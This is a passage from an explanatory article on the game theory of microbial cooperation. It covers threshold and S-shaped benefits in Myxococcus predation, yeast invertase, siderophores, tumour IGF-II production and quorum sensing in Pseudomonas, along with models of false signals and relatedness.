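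Extra predators need not help. Twice as many cells release twice as much enzyme and may kill twice as many prey, but they must share the food among twice as many cells. Each cell gains only if the group more than doubles its kill. This could happen if the secreted substance kills only above a minimum concentration. If a substance spreads steadily from a cell on a surface and nothing breaks it down, its concentration is inversely proportional to the distance from the cell. Two cells side by side then reach the lethal concentration at twice the distance that one does, which gives four times the area and twice the area per predator. The gain shrinks if the substance breaks down on the way, and some of the extra prey die far from the predators, where competitors may absorb the nutrients first. A single cell could also reach a higher concentration by secreting for longer.

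*The Predation Strategy of Myxococcus xanthus* (Thiery and Kaimer, 2020) describes time-lapse films in which a single cell killed cells of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. But another study it cites found that single cells usually left the prey they had killed without digesting it, presumably because one cell makes too little enzyme. Yet mutants that cannot form stable swarms were better predators than normal cells, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison of *M. xanthus* to a wolf pack.

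Killing and digestion may therefore pose different problems. *A Tad-like apparatus is required for contact-dependent prey killing* (2021) identified cell machinery that *Myxococcus* needs to kill prey by touching it. Killing by contact needs no build-up of a shared substance, so it leaves little room for a threshold, although neighbours may still feed on the remains. Digestion relies on secreted enzymes and could still depend on the number of cells. According to *Predatory Mechanisms of Myxobacteria* (2026), the historical view is that predation works mainly through jointly released enzymes. The paper also shows that the weapons depend on the prey. For example, cells that could not make one antibiotic were worse at preying on *E. coli* but no worse at preying on another bacterium, *Micrococcus luteus*.

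In *The Limits of Our Explanation* (2024), the philosopher Saira Khan notes that researchers have often assumed this behaviour is a linear public goods game, in which production should disappear unless something else, such as relatedness or punishment, supports it. Khan finds that none of the usual explanations clearly fits predation, and suggests that the assumption about the game may be wrong. If prey cells die only when enough predators secrete, a predator whose contribution completes the required amount gains directly from making it.

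The suggestion is sound, but Khan goes too far in concluding that cooperation can be maintained in any nonlinear game without relatedness or punishment. In a threshold game, producers still disappear if they start below a tipping fraction. Production also disappears if it reduces a producer's fitness too much, as Khan acknowledges for S-shaped benefits, and the largest reduction at which it can persist is very small when a great many cells share the good.

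Marshall and Whitworth favour a third possibility besides the linear game and the threshold game. They argue that *Myxococcus* cells feed side by side without cooperating, like two fruit pickers who would pick just as much in separate orchards, whereas in a linear public goods game every additional contributor makes all the others better off. As evidence, they point to features that keep the benefits near the producer. The bacteria pack some enzymes into small membrane bubbles, which drift more slowly than single molecules and seem to stay attached to the cell, and some of these enzymes break down unusually quickly.

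Cheats would be informative here, but Marshall and Whitworth knew of no description of cheating in predation. Microbiologists have found cheats in another group activity of *Myxococcus*. When it starves, about 100,000 cells gather into a mound, where roughly a tenth of them become spores and most of the rest die. This does require a minimum population, and some strains cheat by contributing less than their share of dying cells. Khan adds that several mutations that disrupt mound formation also weaken predation, so a cell that contributes less to one activity may do worse in the other. Selection would then act on both games at once.

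Khan also reports that density clearly affects feeding with some prey but has almost no effect with others. Khan lists whether killing and digesting live prey requires a threshold amount of secretion as an open question for experiments. The only curve researchers have measured so far for *Myxococcus* is for growth on a dissolved protein, so the threshold for live prey is an assumption.

### Yeast that keeps 1 per cent of its sugar

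Baker's yeast is a clearer case, because researchers mixed producers and non-producers and measured the benefit. Yeast cells cannot easily use sucrose (table sugar) directly. They make an enzyme called invertase, which sits in the cell's outer wall and splits sucrose into the simpler sugars glucose and fructose. Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009), in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, estimated that about 99 per cent of these sugars diffuse away before the cell that split the sucrose can import them.

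Researchers grew normal yeast cells together with a strain that lacked the invertase gene, in well-mixed cultures. Non-producers spread when they were rare among producers, as expected for a public good. But over a wide range of conditions, producers also spread when they were rare among non-producers. The two types therefore settled into a stable mix, as in a snowdrift game where one contributor is enough.

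The explanation lies in the benefit curve. Gore and colleagues measured growth at different glucose concentrations and found that it rose roughly with the concentration to the power of 0.15. Growth on this curve rises very steeply at first and then hardly at all, so doubling the sugar speeds up growth by only 11 per cent. Their model sets the sugar available when everyone produces to 1. If a share x of the population produces, a non-producer gets 0.99x, and a producer gets the same amount plus the 0.01 that it keeps. Raising these amounts to the power of 0.15 gives the benefits:

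| Share of producers | Benefit to a producer | Benefit to a non-producer | Producer's extra benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0.501 | 0 | 0.501 |
| 1% | 0.556 | 0.500 | 0.055 |
| 10% | 0.717 | 0.707 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.003 |
| Almost 100% | 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

A producer keeps only 1 per cent of the sugar it makes, but when nobody else produces, that is enough for it to grow half as fast as it would in a population of producers. When others produce plenty, the same 1 per cent adds almost nothing to its growth. If production lowers growth by 0.01, producers become more common when they make up less than about 10 per cent of the population and less common when they make up more. If it lowers growth by 0.03, the stable share is about 2.5 per cent. Neither case has a tipping fraction, because the first producer gains the most.

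If the benefit were instead proportional to the sugar, the extra benefit would be 0.01 whatever the share of producers in the population. Producers would take over if production reduced their growth by less than that, and die out if it reduced their growth by more. Coexistence therefore requires both that producers keep a private share of the sugar and that the benefit levels off as sugar increases. With no private share, producers would always grow more slowly than non-producers.

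The power law probably exaggerates the benefit of the first sugar molecules, since a cell that gets almost no sugar may not grow at all. But Gore and colleagues observed in the cultures that producers spread when rare, so that finding does not depend on the formula. Their producers needed the amino acid histidine from the medium, so limiting it made producing invertase a greater burden and reduced the producers' share. Adding glucose, which all the cells could use without invertase, also reduced their share.

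Gore and colleagues measured the response to glucose and the outcome of competition, then used a model connecting the two to infer the benefit at each share of producers. Normal yeast also makes much less invertase when glucose is plentiful, so the cells are not the fixed producers that the model describes.

### Iron-scavenging bacteria and the size of the group

It is less clear whether the first producer of siderophores gains at all. A single cell that releases a few of these iron-binding molecules may lose nearly all of them, while a dense group may recover a good part of its iron. Cornforth, Sumpter and colleagues (2012) modelled the consequences in *Synergy and Group Size in Microbial Cooperation*, comparing benefits that level off, accelerate or follow an S-shaped curve. They argue that S-shaped benefits are common in microbes and that the effect of group size depends strongly on the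 curve.

Researchers found that microbes can get stuck in an "evolutionary trap" when the benefit is S-shaped. In a simplified example, suppose a group makes a total amount Z of siderophore, each cell's benefit is Z²/(1 + Z²), and making each unit reduces the producer's net benefit by 0.3. A little extra production then raises the producer's net benefit only if the total is already between about 0.16 and 1.45 units. Selection moves groups that start above 0.16 towards 1.45, where each cell gets about 68 per cent of the maximum benefit, but groups that start below 0.16 lose production altogether. A mutation that raises output only slightly therefore cannot bring a population of non-producers above the 0.16 threshold.

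Larger groups can escape the trap and start production more easily. In this example, each cell must make 0.08 units to reach the tipping point in a group of two, but only 0.016 in a group of ten. Each cell in a larger group eventually makes less, however, much as in threshold games. Cornforth and colleagues found that cells could avoid the trap by adjusting production to density, which many bacteria do.

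The model assumes its benefit curves, so it does not establish which one siderophores follow. Khan cites experiments on the siderophore of *Pseudomonas putida* as evidence that its benefit is nonlinear. Khan also cites Paul Rainey and colleagues, who argued that siderophore production can stop being a social dilemma after a small change in nutrients. The benefit also depends on iron. Where iron is plentiful, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* makes fewer siderophores, and the benefit of more would be close to zero at any density.

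Infections provide evidence that the benefit is at least shared. West and Griffin describe long-term studies of *P. aeruginosa* in the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that makes the lungs prone to infection. Over the years, the bacteria stop making siderophores but keep the ability to take them up. They lose that ability only after all the other strains have stopped production too. They still need to scavenge iron, and then rely more on another system that takes it from the blood pigment haem. This system seems less efficient, but other cells cannot exploit it.

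The loss of production is consistent with a linear public goods game, a threshold game that started with the fraction of producers below the tipping point, or a threshold game in which making the good lowered fitness too much. It therefore shows that free riding occurred, but not how the benefit depends on the fraction of producers.

### Tumour cells that share a growth factor

The most direct test of a nonlinear game with both a tipping fraction and a stable mix comes from cancer research. Tumours usually contain several genetically different types of cell, although the fastest-growing type might be expected to replace the others. In *Heterogeneity for IGF-II production maintained by public goods dynamics*, Archetti, Ferraro and Christofori (2015) tested whether a shared growth factor, insulin-like growth factor II (IGF-II), could keep two types together. IGF-II makes many kinds of cancer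 cell divide faster and protects them from dying.

The producers were pancreatic tumour cells from mice genetically modified to develop such tumours. The non-producers came from mice with the same modification but without the IGF-II gene. When the two types were cultured separately without added IGF-II, the non-producers grew more slowly. Adding IGF-II to the medium hardly affected the producers, but it sped up the non-producers, whose growth followed an S-shaped curve as the concentration rose. At high concentrations the non-producers grew faster than the producers, which indicates that making IGF-II slows a cell's growth.

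The researchers also grew the cells in used medium from earlier cultures. Medium from producers made the non-producers grow faster, even faster than the producers. Medium from non-producers had no significant effect. This suggests that something the producers had secreted, most likely IGF-II, sped up their growth.

To predict what would happen in mixtures, Archetti and colleagues used a public goods game with an S-shaped benefit. In one of their examples, with a group of 30 cells, the benefit rises fastest when about six produce. A lone producer adds about 4.5 per cent of the maximum benefit to its own growth. Averaged over random groups, one more producer can add at most about 8.5 per cent.

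If the cost is below 4.5 per cent of the maximum benefit, producers spread even when they are rare. If it is above 8.5 per cent, they die out from any starting share. Between the two, producers persist only if they start above a tipping fraction, and they then settle into a stable mix with non-producers. At a cost of 6 per cent, for example, the tipping fraction is about 5 per cent of the cells, and producers settle at about a third.

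Archetti and colleagues varied the benefit of making IGF-II because they could not easily change the burden of making it. Cell cultures need serum, a fluid from blood that contains nutrients and growth factors, including IGF-II. With more serum, the producers' own IGF-II matters less, so its benefit is smaller relative to that burden. The model predicts that as serum increases, the stable share of producers falls and the tipping fraction rises, until producers can no longer persist.

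The researchers grew mixtures of the two types, varying the starting share of producers and the amount of serum. They had given the producers a gene for a fluorescent protein so a machine could count each type, typically in samples of 50,000 cells. With 10 per cent serum, the usual amount for these cells, the producers declined rapidly. With little serum they increased, although the non-producers never disappeared. At intermediate levels the two types coexisted, except in some cultures that started with few producers, where the producers died out.

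Changes in the producers' share over five days of growth showed the same pattern. At lower serum levels, producers became more common when they started at an intermediate share, but less common when they started very rare or very common. Adding IGF-II had a similar effect to adding serum. The mixed cultures also grew fastest at an intermediate share of producers. The model predicts this because the last few producers add almost nothing to the benefit.

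The tumour cells therefore differed from the yeast, in which producers spread however rare they were. The results are what one would expect from an S-shaped benefit with a moderate cost, and the effects of added IGF-II support this interpretation. But the experiment does not allow a precise estimate of the cost of IGF-II alone, because any burden from the fluorescent protein would fall only on the producers, and the two cell lines may differ in ways other than the missing gene.

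Archetti and colleagues suggest that the game may explain why some tumours relapse after treatments that reduce growth factors. The tumour would shrink at first, but it would then need more producers to reach the same benefit, and selection would raise their share until growth recovered. The cell culture results are consistent with this idea, but the experiments did not include any treatment.

### How many neighbours does a tumour cell have?

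Group size is the weakest link between these experiments and the game. *Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games* fitted another model to the same tumour data and noted that nobody had measured or estimated how many neighbours each cell interacted with. Archetti and colleagues used groups of 30 in one illustration and 10 in others. The size matters because each producer contributes a smaller share of the total in a larger group. If IGF-II reached 100 cells instead of 30 and the benefit curve stayed the same, the highest cost at which production could persist would fall from 8.5 per cent of the maximum benefit to less than 3 per cent.

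Another assumption is random grouping of cells. In a dish, the cells grow in a layer attached to the bottom and daughter cells stay close together, so producers tend to have producers as neighbours. Archetti had already dropped this assumption in a 2014 model that placed cells on a regular grid and let the secreted molecule reach beyond the nearest neighbours. In the 2015 study, Archetti and colleagues simulated 1,000 cells on an irregular, tissue-like network with an average of six neighbours per cell. Producers and non-producers also coexisted in this network, in patches that kept shifting. The farther the growth factor spread, the smaller the share of producers and the slower the tumour grew.

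The simulations show that coexistence does not require random mixing, but they do not establish that the benefit curve and diffusion range in the dish matched those in the model. *Share, but unequally* explains the coexistence of IGF-II producers and non-producers with a different model, based on how the growth factor is divided between the two types. In this model, they coexist only in a narrow range of external IGF-II concentrations. They cooperate when there is no external IGF-II and compete when there is a surplus.

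Unequal sharing also allows yeast producers to persist, but with a benefit that levels off it would not explain why tumour cell producers sometimes died out when they started rare. That observation favours an S-shaped benefit, as does the measured response of the non-producers to IGF-II. Archetti and colleagues measured growth at a given concentration of IGF-II, but they assumed that the concentration is proportional to the share of producers. They also chose the group size, the cost and the exact curve of the game. Repeating the mixtures at several cell densities while measuring IGF-II in the medium would directly test the assumed link between producers and concentration.

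## Quorum sensing: producing only when enough cells are present

The games so far mostly divide individuals into contributors and non-contributors, but many bacteria can be either. They make little of a shared enzyme while they are few and start full production when they are many, which microbiologists call quorum sensing. In a threshold game, this could keep a cell from spending resources on a shared benefit when too few others contribute.

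### How the switch works

Microbiologists first described this kind of switch in *Vibrio fischeri*, a bacterium that glows inside the light organ of a squid. *Bacterial Quorum Sensing and Microbial Community Interactions* (Abisado, Benomar and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works in this species and many others. Each cell steadily makes a small signal molecule, which escapes into the surroundings, so its concentration rises as the cells multiply. Above a certain concentration, the signal binds to a receptor protein inside the cells, and the receptor attaches to DNA and activates a set of genes. These often include the gene for making the signal, so cells that have switched on release more of it and help switch on the rest.

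In *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, an enzyme called LasI makes the main signal and a receptor called LasR detects it. LasR then activates the genes for several secreted proteases, including elastase, which the bacterium needs in order to live on protein.

Popat, Cornforth and colleagues (2015), in *Collective sensing and collective responses in quorum-sensing bacteria*, describe the signal's concentration S with one equation:

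dS/dt = N(p + aS) − (m + u)S

Here N is the density of cells, p is the rate at which each cell makes signal when none is present, and a is the strength of the feedback. Flow and diffusion remove the signal at rate m, and it breaks down at rate u. At low densities, the signal concentration S settles at Np/(m + u − aN). Once aN exceeds m + u, the feedback outpaces the losses and S rises rapidly. The quorum is therefore a density of (m + u)/a.

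This formula does not include the enzyme that the cells will make, so the quorum that triggers the switch need not match the threshold k for the benefit. Natural selection may bring the two close together, but a mutation can change one without the other. *A balancing act* (2023) reports an experiment with *P. aeruginosa* strains whose LasR was more or less sensitive than normal. On casein, the sensitive strain grew faster than normal bacteria and the insensitive one grew more slowly. On predigested casein, all three grew equally well. The sensitive strain's early advantage on casein did not last, since its number of living cells fell about fourfold over the following 20 hours.

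### Density or diffusion

The formula also shows why biologists disagree about what the signal indicates. If a is 1 and u is 10, cells in still liquid switch on at a density of 10, but they need a density of 100 if flow removes the signal at a rate of 90. A high signal level therefore doesn't show whether a cell has many neighbours or is in a sheltered place.

Popat and colleagues describe three interpretations of quorum sensing. The traditional one is that cells measure their density. Redfield argued instead that they measure diffusion, because bacteria outside the laboratory rarely reach the densities found in a flask, and a cell benefits from detecting whether an enzyme that takes a lot of energy to make will stay nearby. Hense and colleagues proposed that the distinction makes little difference to the cell, because if a signal that takes little energy to make accumulates, an enzyme probably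 will too, whatever the reason.

Efficiency sensing works only if the signal and the enzyme behave alike, but an enzyme may last much longer than the signal. When flow removes both the enzyme and the food it releases, the cell density needed to make secretion worthwhile rises faster than linearly with flow, while the quorum for one signal rises linearly.

Many bacteria use two signals, which would let them follow such a curve more closely. Suppose that the stable signal from the example works alongside a fragile one, which breaks down at a rate of 120 and has a feedback strength of 3:

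| Removal by flow | Quorum, stable signal | Quorum, fragile signal | Density at which both are on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 45 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 90 | 100 | 70 | 100 |

If a gene responds only when both signals are on, the cell density required to activate it rises by 15 units when the flow increases from 0 to 45, and by another 45 units when the flow increases from 45 to 90. Popat and colleagues report that *P. aeruginosa* controls some of its secreted products this way. In their data, genes for secreted proteins made up about 1.4 per cent of the genome but 6.1 per cent of the genes under quorum control, which suggests that quorum sensing is largely, though not only, a means of controlling shared goods.

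Moreno-Gámez, Hochberg and van Doorn (2023), in *Quorum sensing as a mechanism to harness the wisdom of the crowds*, propose that each cell has its own imprecise information about the environment and that the cells pool it by releasing and sensing signal molecules. The cells would then be averaging their estimates instead of measuring how many cells are present.

### When it pays to wait

Whether a cell does better by producing only when enough others are present depends on the shapes of the cost and benefit curves. Heilmann, Krishna and Kerr (2015), in *Why do bacteria regulate public goods by quorum sensing?*, calculated the best rate of production for a population of identical cells as it grows. In their main examples, the cost rises in proportion to production, and the benefit either rises more and more slowly until it levels off, or accelerates first and then levels off.

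Proteases could have either kind of benefit curve, depending on where they cut. An enzyme that trims small pieces off the end of a protein releases food from the first cut, while one that cuts at random places rarely releases a piece small enough for a cell to absorb until many cuts have accumulated.

The rates below follow from their equations. A rate of 1 would reduce growth by as much as the good could ever increase it.

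| Number of cells | Best rate, benefit levels off from the start | Best rate, benefit accelerates first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

With the benefit that levels off, production should start at 25 cells and increase smoothly. With the accelerating benefit, it should jump from zero to 0.41 at about 49 cells, because starting at a low level would reduce growth. In a population of 50, producing at 0.41 raises growth slightly, by 0.007, while producing at 0.1 lowers it by 0.023.

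Even when the benefit has no threshold, a cell does best to wait, because below 25 cells even the first bit of enzyme is so diluted that it adds less to the cell's growth than making it takes away. So a bacterium's use of quorum sensing to control an enzyme is not evidence that the benefit requires a minimum amount of enzyme, or even that each added amount helps more than the last.

A switch is indeed more necessary when the good is accelerating. Heilmann and colleagues found that a population can gain overall by producing a levelling-off good at a constant rate, but that producing an accelerating good at any constant rate was worse than producing none. A sudden jump in production calls for strong signal feedback. This feedback makes a population slow to switch off, because cells that are already on keep the signal high after their numbers have fallen. The delay should matter little to *V.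 fischeri*, since the squid expels most of its bacteria each morning. For bacteria whose numbers decline gradually, Heilmann and colleagues predict feedback of intermediate strength.

Their calculation finds what is best for a clone and leaves out free riders. The earlier model of random groups of five includes them. In that model, a group needs three contributors, and contributing lowers a cell's payoff by 0.2. Cooperators could also have a receptor that lets them contribute only when the group has enough cooperators to succeed. If the receptor lowers their payoff by 0.01 whether or not they contribute, the tipping fraction falls from 24 per cent to about 5 per cent, while the stable share stays at 76 per cent. Quorum sensing makes cooperation much easier to start, but a single mutant with the receptor still loses 0.01.

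Once cooperators are common, the receptor gives little net benefit, and a cell that always contributed would do about as well. When 76 per cent of cells are cooperators, a cooperator has a less than 5 per cent chance of being in a group too small to succeed, so the receptor saves it about 0.009.

### Does the benefit depend on density?

Microbiologists long assumed that secreted products are more useful in dense populations, but they had not tested this by varying density and quorum sensing separately, which is difficult because dense populations switch on quorum sensing by themselves. Darch, West and colleagues (2012), in *Density-dependent fitness benefits in quorum-sensing bacterial populations*, solved this problem with a *P. aeruginosa* mutant that lacks LasI. The mutant doesn't make the main signal but still responds to it, so the researchers could turn on production by adding synthetic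 signal.

Researchers set the population density of bacterial cultures by varying the supply of casamino acids, a food that cells can absorb directly. Every culture also had the same amount of albumin, a protein that the bacteria can use only after secreted proteases break it down. The researchers divided the final density with signal by the final density without it, and this ratio was higher in denser cultures (p < 0.0001). At low density, the signal activated the bacteria, but they gained little from it.

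Three controls support this result. When the researchers added ready-made elastase, so that the bacteria no longer needed their own, the benefit of the signal did not change with density. The same was true when they replaced albumin with adenosine, which the bacteria digest inside the cell with an enzyme that is also under quorum control. Finally, sparse bacteria might have gained less because they had responded less strongly to the signal. Much larger doses of two kinds of signal made their elastase gene more active than in dense cultures, but they still did not grow significantly better (p = 0.15).

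Sparse cells in the experiment can produce the enzyme but gain little from it, which separates the effect of a quorum on production from the benefit of the enzyme. The experiment does not reveal a threshold. The benefit rose with density, but the amount of casamino acids varied only fourfold, too narrow a range to tell whether the benefit required a minimum density, accelerated or increased steadily. Darch and colleagues also reject treating density and diffusion as competing explanations, because diffusion affects how much of the benefit reaches a cell's neighbours.

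### Mutants that ignore the signal

Bacteria without a working LasR receptor cannot respond to the signal and make very little protease. In *Putting theory to the test* (2024), cultures of normal bacteria fed gelatin, another protein, grew from an optical density (a measure of cloudiness) of about 0.05 to 0.8, while cultures of the mutants alone stayed near 0.05. Mutants that started as 1 per cent of a mixed culture increased to 4.3 per cent. If the mixed culture grew about as dense as the normal one, the mutants multiplied roughly 70-fold on food they could not have digested themselves.

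Such mutants also arise on their own when researchers repeatedly transfer normal *P. aeruginosa* to fresh casein medium. Abisado and colleagues report that LasR mutants appear in fewer than 100 generations and increase to 25–50 per cent of the population. Sandoz, Mitzimberg and Schuster were among the first to study this, in *Social cheating in Pseudomonas aeruginosa quorum sensing* (2007). According to Discover's *cooperating bacteria are vulnerable to slackers*, they found that growth plummeted when there were enough mutants, but that many mutants acquired further mutations that restored protease production, usually in time to prevent a collapse.

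A threshold game predicts a stable mix of producers and free riders. In a shaken flask, however, one cell's enzyme almost never determines whether the population reaches the threshold, so other mechanisms are more likely to stop non-producing mutants from taking over.

One check on LasR mutants is that the receptor also controls things a cell keeps for itself, such as the adenosine enzyme. When researchers add adenosine to the casein medium, LasR mutants do not spread. Producers may also poison the mutants. *P. aeruginosa* uses quorum sensing to control both cyanide production and cyanide resistance, so LasR mutants should be more vulnerable. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In *Collaboration between a temperate phage and Pseudomonas aeruginosa quorum sensing* (2025), a strain from a patient kept LasR mutants in check without making any cyanide, with the help, according to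 the title, of a virus that lives in the bacteria.

Nutrients also affect whether producers and mutants can coexist. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *A Metabolic Trade-Off Modulates Policing of Social Cheaters*, found that the two reached a stable balance on casein with ammonium sulfate as a nitrogen source. Without the ammonium sulfate, the mutants took over and the population collapsed.

When researchers transfer a drop of culture to fresh medium, they carry over some of the protease in it. Loarca, Díaz and colleagues (2019) found, in *Seeding Public Goods Is Essential for Maintaining Cooperation in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, that this protease also helps maintain cooperation. When they washed the cells first to remove it, populations of two strains collapsed after seven daily transfers as the mutants spread. Of the eight unwashed control cultures, three collapsed, none before the 24th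 transfer. Adding protease from another bacterium to the washed cultures restored growth and reduced the share of mutants.

Washing away the leftover enzyme lengthened the time before normal bacteria started growing from two hours to nine. With mutants present, it took 12 hours, and the normal bacteria then grew more slowly. The leftover enzyme had apparently supplied enough food to sustain the producers while they were too few to feed the population. Threshold models describe this kind of producer shortage at low density, but an experimenter can overcome it by adding a little enzyme.

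Some cells fail to produce even though they are not mutants. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral heterogeneity in quorum sensing can stabilize social cooperation in microbial populations*, transferred normal *P. aeruginosa* on casein every day and tested 100 colonies each time. Colonies that made no visible protease but had an intact LasR gene appeared after the first transfer, and LasR mutants appeared after the fifth. The colonies with intact genes started producing again, after a delay, when they got fresh food. In competition with a strain that always had working LasR, their share grew only when they started below about 25 per cent of the population. These cells don't fit the models, which treat cooperators and defectors as fixed types.

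LasR mutants can also exploit normal bacteria outside lab cultures. In mouse wounds, they did worse than normal bacteria when each strain infected alone, but outgrew them in mixed infections, and the mice were less ill. In some other settings, however, LasR mutants simply grow better than normal bacteria, so finding them in a patient does not prove that they are free riding.

### False signals

A cell can also cheat by sending a signal and then failing to produce. Neighbours that respond to the signal may start producing, and the cheat benefits from what they make. Czárán, Scheuring and colleagues (2024), in *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication*, studied when this works. They modelled systems in which the signal is a by-product of the shared good, as in *Lactococcus lactis*, which makes a little of the toxin nisin all the time and much more when it senses enough nisin around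 it.

In the model, each cell has three genes that can be on or off. One is for making the good, one for sending an extra dose of signal and one for responding to the signal. They combine into eight strategies:

| Strategy | Makes the good | Sends extra signal | Responds to signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | never | no | no |
| Voyeur | never | no | yes |
| Liar | never | yes | no |
| Curious liar | never | yes | yes |
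| Trusty | always | no | no |
| Bouncer | always | yes | no |
| Smart | if there is a quorum | no | yes |
| Nerd | if there is a quorum | yes | yes |

Cells interact in groups of nine. Each cell carries a burden of 1 for maintenance, plus more if it produces the good, responds to signal or sends extra signal. Any cell that can make the good also gives off one dose of signal at no added burden, even while it is not producing. If at least k cells in the group produce, each member's total burden falls by a fixed percentage.

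In very large populations with random groups, only Lazy, Trusty and Smart can persist. The mixes below follow from the model's cost rules when three producers are needed and producing costs 0.3:

| Cost reduction after success | Cost of responding | Cooperators that persist | Tipping fraction | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 | none | none | none |
| 50% | 0.01 | Smart | 0.04 | 0.35 |
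| 65% | 0.20 | Trusty | 0.21 | 0.42 |

When the cost reduction is 50 per cent, Trusty cells competing with Lazy cells alone die out from any starting share, so cooperation depends on the switch. The switch is not worth having when responding is a heavy burden on the cell. At the stable share of 35 per cent, a group of nine has about three cooperators on average, which is the number needed, so it is hard to predict whether any particular group will succeed. Czárán and colleagues conclude that quorum sensing is most useful when success is this hard to predict.

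Czárán and colleagues also simulated 90,000 cells on a grid, where each cell interacted with its eight neighbours and all three genes could mutate. Liars appeared only when signalling and responding both placed little burden on the cell, and even then rarely. Bouncers and Nerds, which exaggerate their contribution, never became more common than mutation alone would make them. They explain this by the burden of signalling, which a liar bears but a cooperator does not.

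Another reason, which may matter more, is that Czárán and colleagues' model always sets the quorum equal to the threshold. Suppose both are three, and a group has two Smart cells and a Liar. The false signal completes the quorum, so the two Smart cells start producing, but two producers are not enough and no cell benefits. Three Smart cells would have produced without the false signal. A Liar can therefore never obtain the good by lying, however little energy its signal takes. It can only make its neighbours waste resources, which might still help it on a grid, where neighbours compete for space.

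Lying benefits a cell if the quorum is higher than the threshold. Suppose the quorum is five and the threshold is still three. Four Smart cells on their own would stay off. With one false signal they switch on and succeed, and the Liar gets the benefit without producing. Czárán and colleagues justify setting the quorum equal to the threshold by arguing that selection removes cells that switch on too early or too late. They did not let the quorum evolve, but they say a slightly modified model could test this.

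Cells would do worse if the quorum differed from the threshold. Suppose that a third of the cells are Smart and the threshold is three. With a quorum of two, the 23 per cent of random groups of nine that contain exactly two Smart cells would produce in vain. With a quorum of five, the 48 per cent that contain three or four would miss a benefit they could have had. This supports the argument that selection should bring the two numbers together, at least in a constant environment. In a changing environment, flow alters the quorum and may not alter the threshold by the same amount.

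The assumption that honest signalling uses no resources is also questionable. Czárán and colleagues themselves describe how a nisin liar could make the toxin at the low signalling level and never increase production. Such a cell would presumably use the same resources as an honest cell does before a quorum is reached. If so, only the match between quorum and threshold would make lying useless.

Most known quorum-sensing systems, including the one that controls elastase in *P. aeruginosa*, use a signal that is separate from the shared good, so a cell can make either one without the other. Czárán and Hoekstra (2009) modelled this kind of system in *Microbial Communication, Cooperation and Cheating*, and cheats were considerably more common than in the 2024 model. Popat and colleagues describe a model by Brown and Johnstone in which cells also vary how much signal they make. Some evolve to signal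 more and produce less, which makes their neighbours produce more. This happens mainly when members of a group are partly but not closely related. Popat, Pollitt and colleagues (2015) found in *Conflict of interest and signal interference* that honest signalling broke down when they let *P. aeruginosa* evolve at reduced relatedness.

### Signalling for a quorum

These models start with a signal that already has a meaning. Pacheco, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2015), in *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum*, asked how a signal could acquire one. In their model, joint effort produces a benefit when the environment is harsh and nothing when it is favourable. For bacteria, these environments could be starvation and abundance. Each individual decides whether to send a costly signal in each environment, and whether to cooperate when most of its group signals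 and when most does not. These four yes-or-no choices give 16 possible strategies.

The game is the hunting game that Pacheco and Skyrms used for lions. It requires a minimum number of contributors, and the benefit keeps rising as more join. In the main example, groups of nine from a population of 100 need five contributors. Over a wide range of conditions, the most common strategy was to signal in harsh times and to cooperate only if most of the group signalled. This happened only when signalling reduced a player's payoff by less than about half as much as cooperating did.

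The strategy does well partly because a lone individual using it loses little. Suppose that cooperating lowers an individual's payoff by 0.5, signalling lowers it by 0.2, and times are harsh half the time. A lone individual that always cooperates among free riders loses 0.5 per round. A lone signaller never sees a majority of signals, so it never cooperates and loses only 0.1 per round on average. This smaller loss makes it easier for the signalling mutant to spread by chance until groups with five signallers appear.

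When harsh times were common, some populations evolved the opposite code, in which silence meant that everyone should cooperate and a signal meant that they should not. Signalling takes resources, so this code uses fewer of them if cooperation is usually needed. Signalling was also more common when the task needed more contributors.

In this model, the quorum is always a majority of the group (five out of nine), while the threshold, the number of contributors needed, varies. The signal also differs from the one in Czárán and colleagues' model in that it indicates that times are harsh, not whether the sender can or will contribute.

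Signalling is itself a threshold game because a majority has to signal. Suppose that everyone cooperates when most of the group signals, but only some individuals signal. With the numbers in the main example, success in harsh times gives each member a net gain of 4.5. If signalling lowers an individual's payoff by 0.2, it is worthwhile only if there is a high enough chance that exactly four of the other eight members signal, so that one more signal makes a majority. This holds when signallers make up between 20 and 80 per cent of a large, well-mixed population. Below 20 per cent signalling dies out, and above 80 per cent some individuals do better to stay silent and rely on others to signal.

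Pacheco and colleagues could not have seen such a mix, because they assumed that mutations are so rare that the whole population nearly always uses one strategy. The silent individuals would correspond to *P. aeruginosa* without LasI, which responds to the signal but does not make it. *The Fitness of Pseudomonas aeruginosa Quorum Sensing Signal Cheats* (2017) points out that researchers have studied these cells far less than they have studied LasR mutants, although making the signal also uses a cell's resources. How well cells without LasI do depends on how easily molecules diffuse through their surroundings.

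## Relatives, neighbours and population density

Most of the calculations so far put individuals in random groups, but lionesses and bacteria often live among relatives. Group size also varies with the number of individuals living in the area, which may itself depend on how well their groups have done.

### Companions that are copies

In the earlier example, groups of five need three contributors and the cost is 0.2. If groups form at random, cooperators die out when they start below 24 per cent of the population. Suppose instead that each companion has the same strategy as the individual through shared ancestry with probability r, and is otherwise a random member of the population. This r is the relatedness of the group, which is one half for full siblings.

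A rare cooperator then finds other cooperators only among its relatives. Its group succeeds if at least two of its four companions inherited the strategy. Among full siblings, this has an 11 in 16 chance, or 69 per cent. The cooperator's average net payoff is 0.49, while nearly all defectors get nothing. Cooperation can therefore spread from a single family.

| Relatedness | Tipping fraction | Stable share of cooperators |
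|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | none | 1 |
| 0.5 | none | 1 |

The stable share rises because defectors now tend to have other defectors as companions, so their groups fail more often. The relatedness needed to remove the tipping fraction rises with the threshold, from about 0.05 if the group needs two contributors to 0.21 for three, 0.42 for four and 0.67 for all five. Full siblings would still face a tipping fraction of 34 per cent if all five had to contribute.

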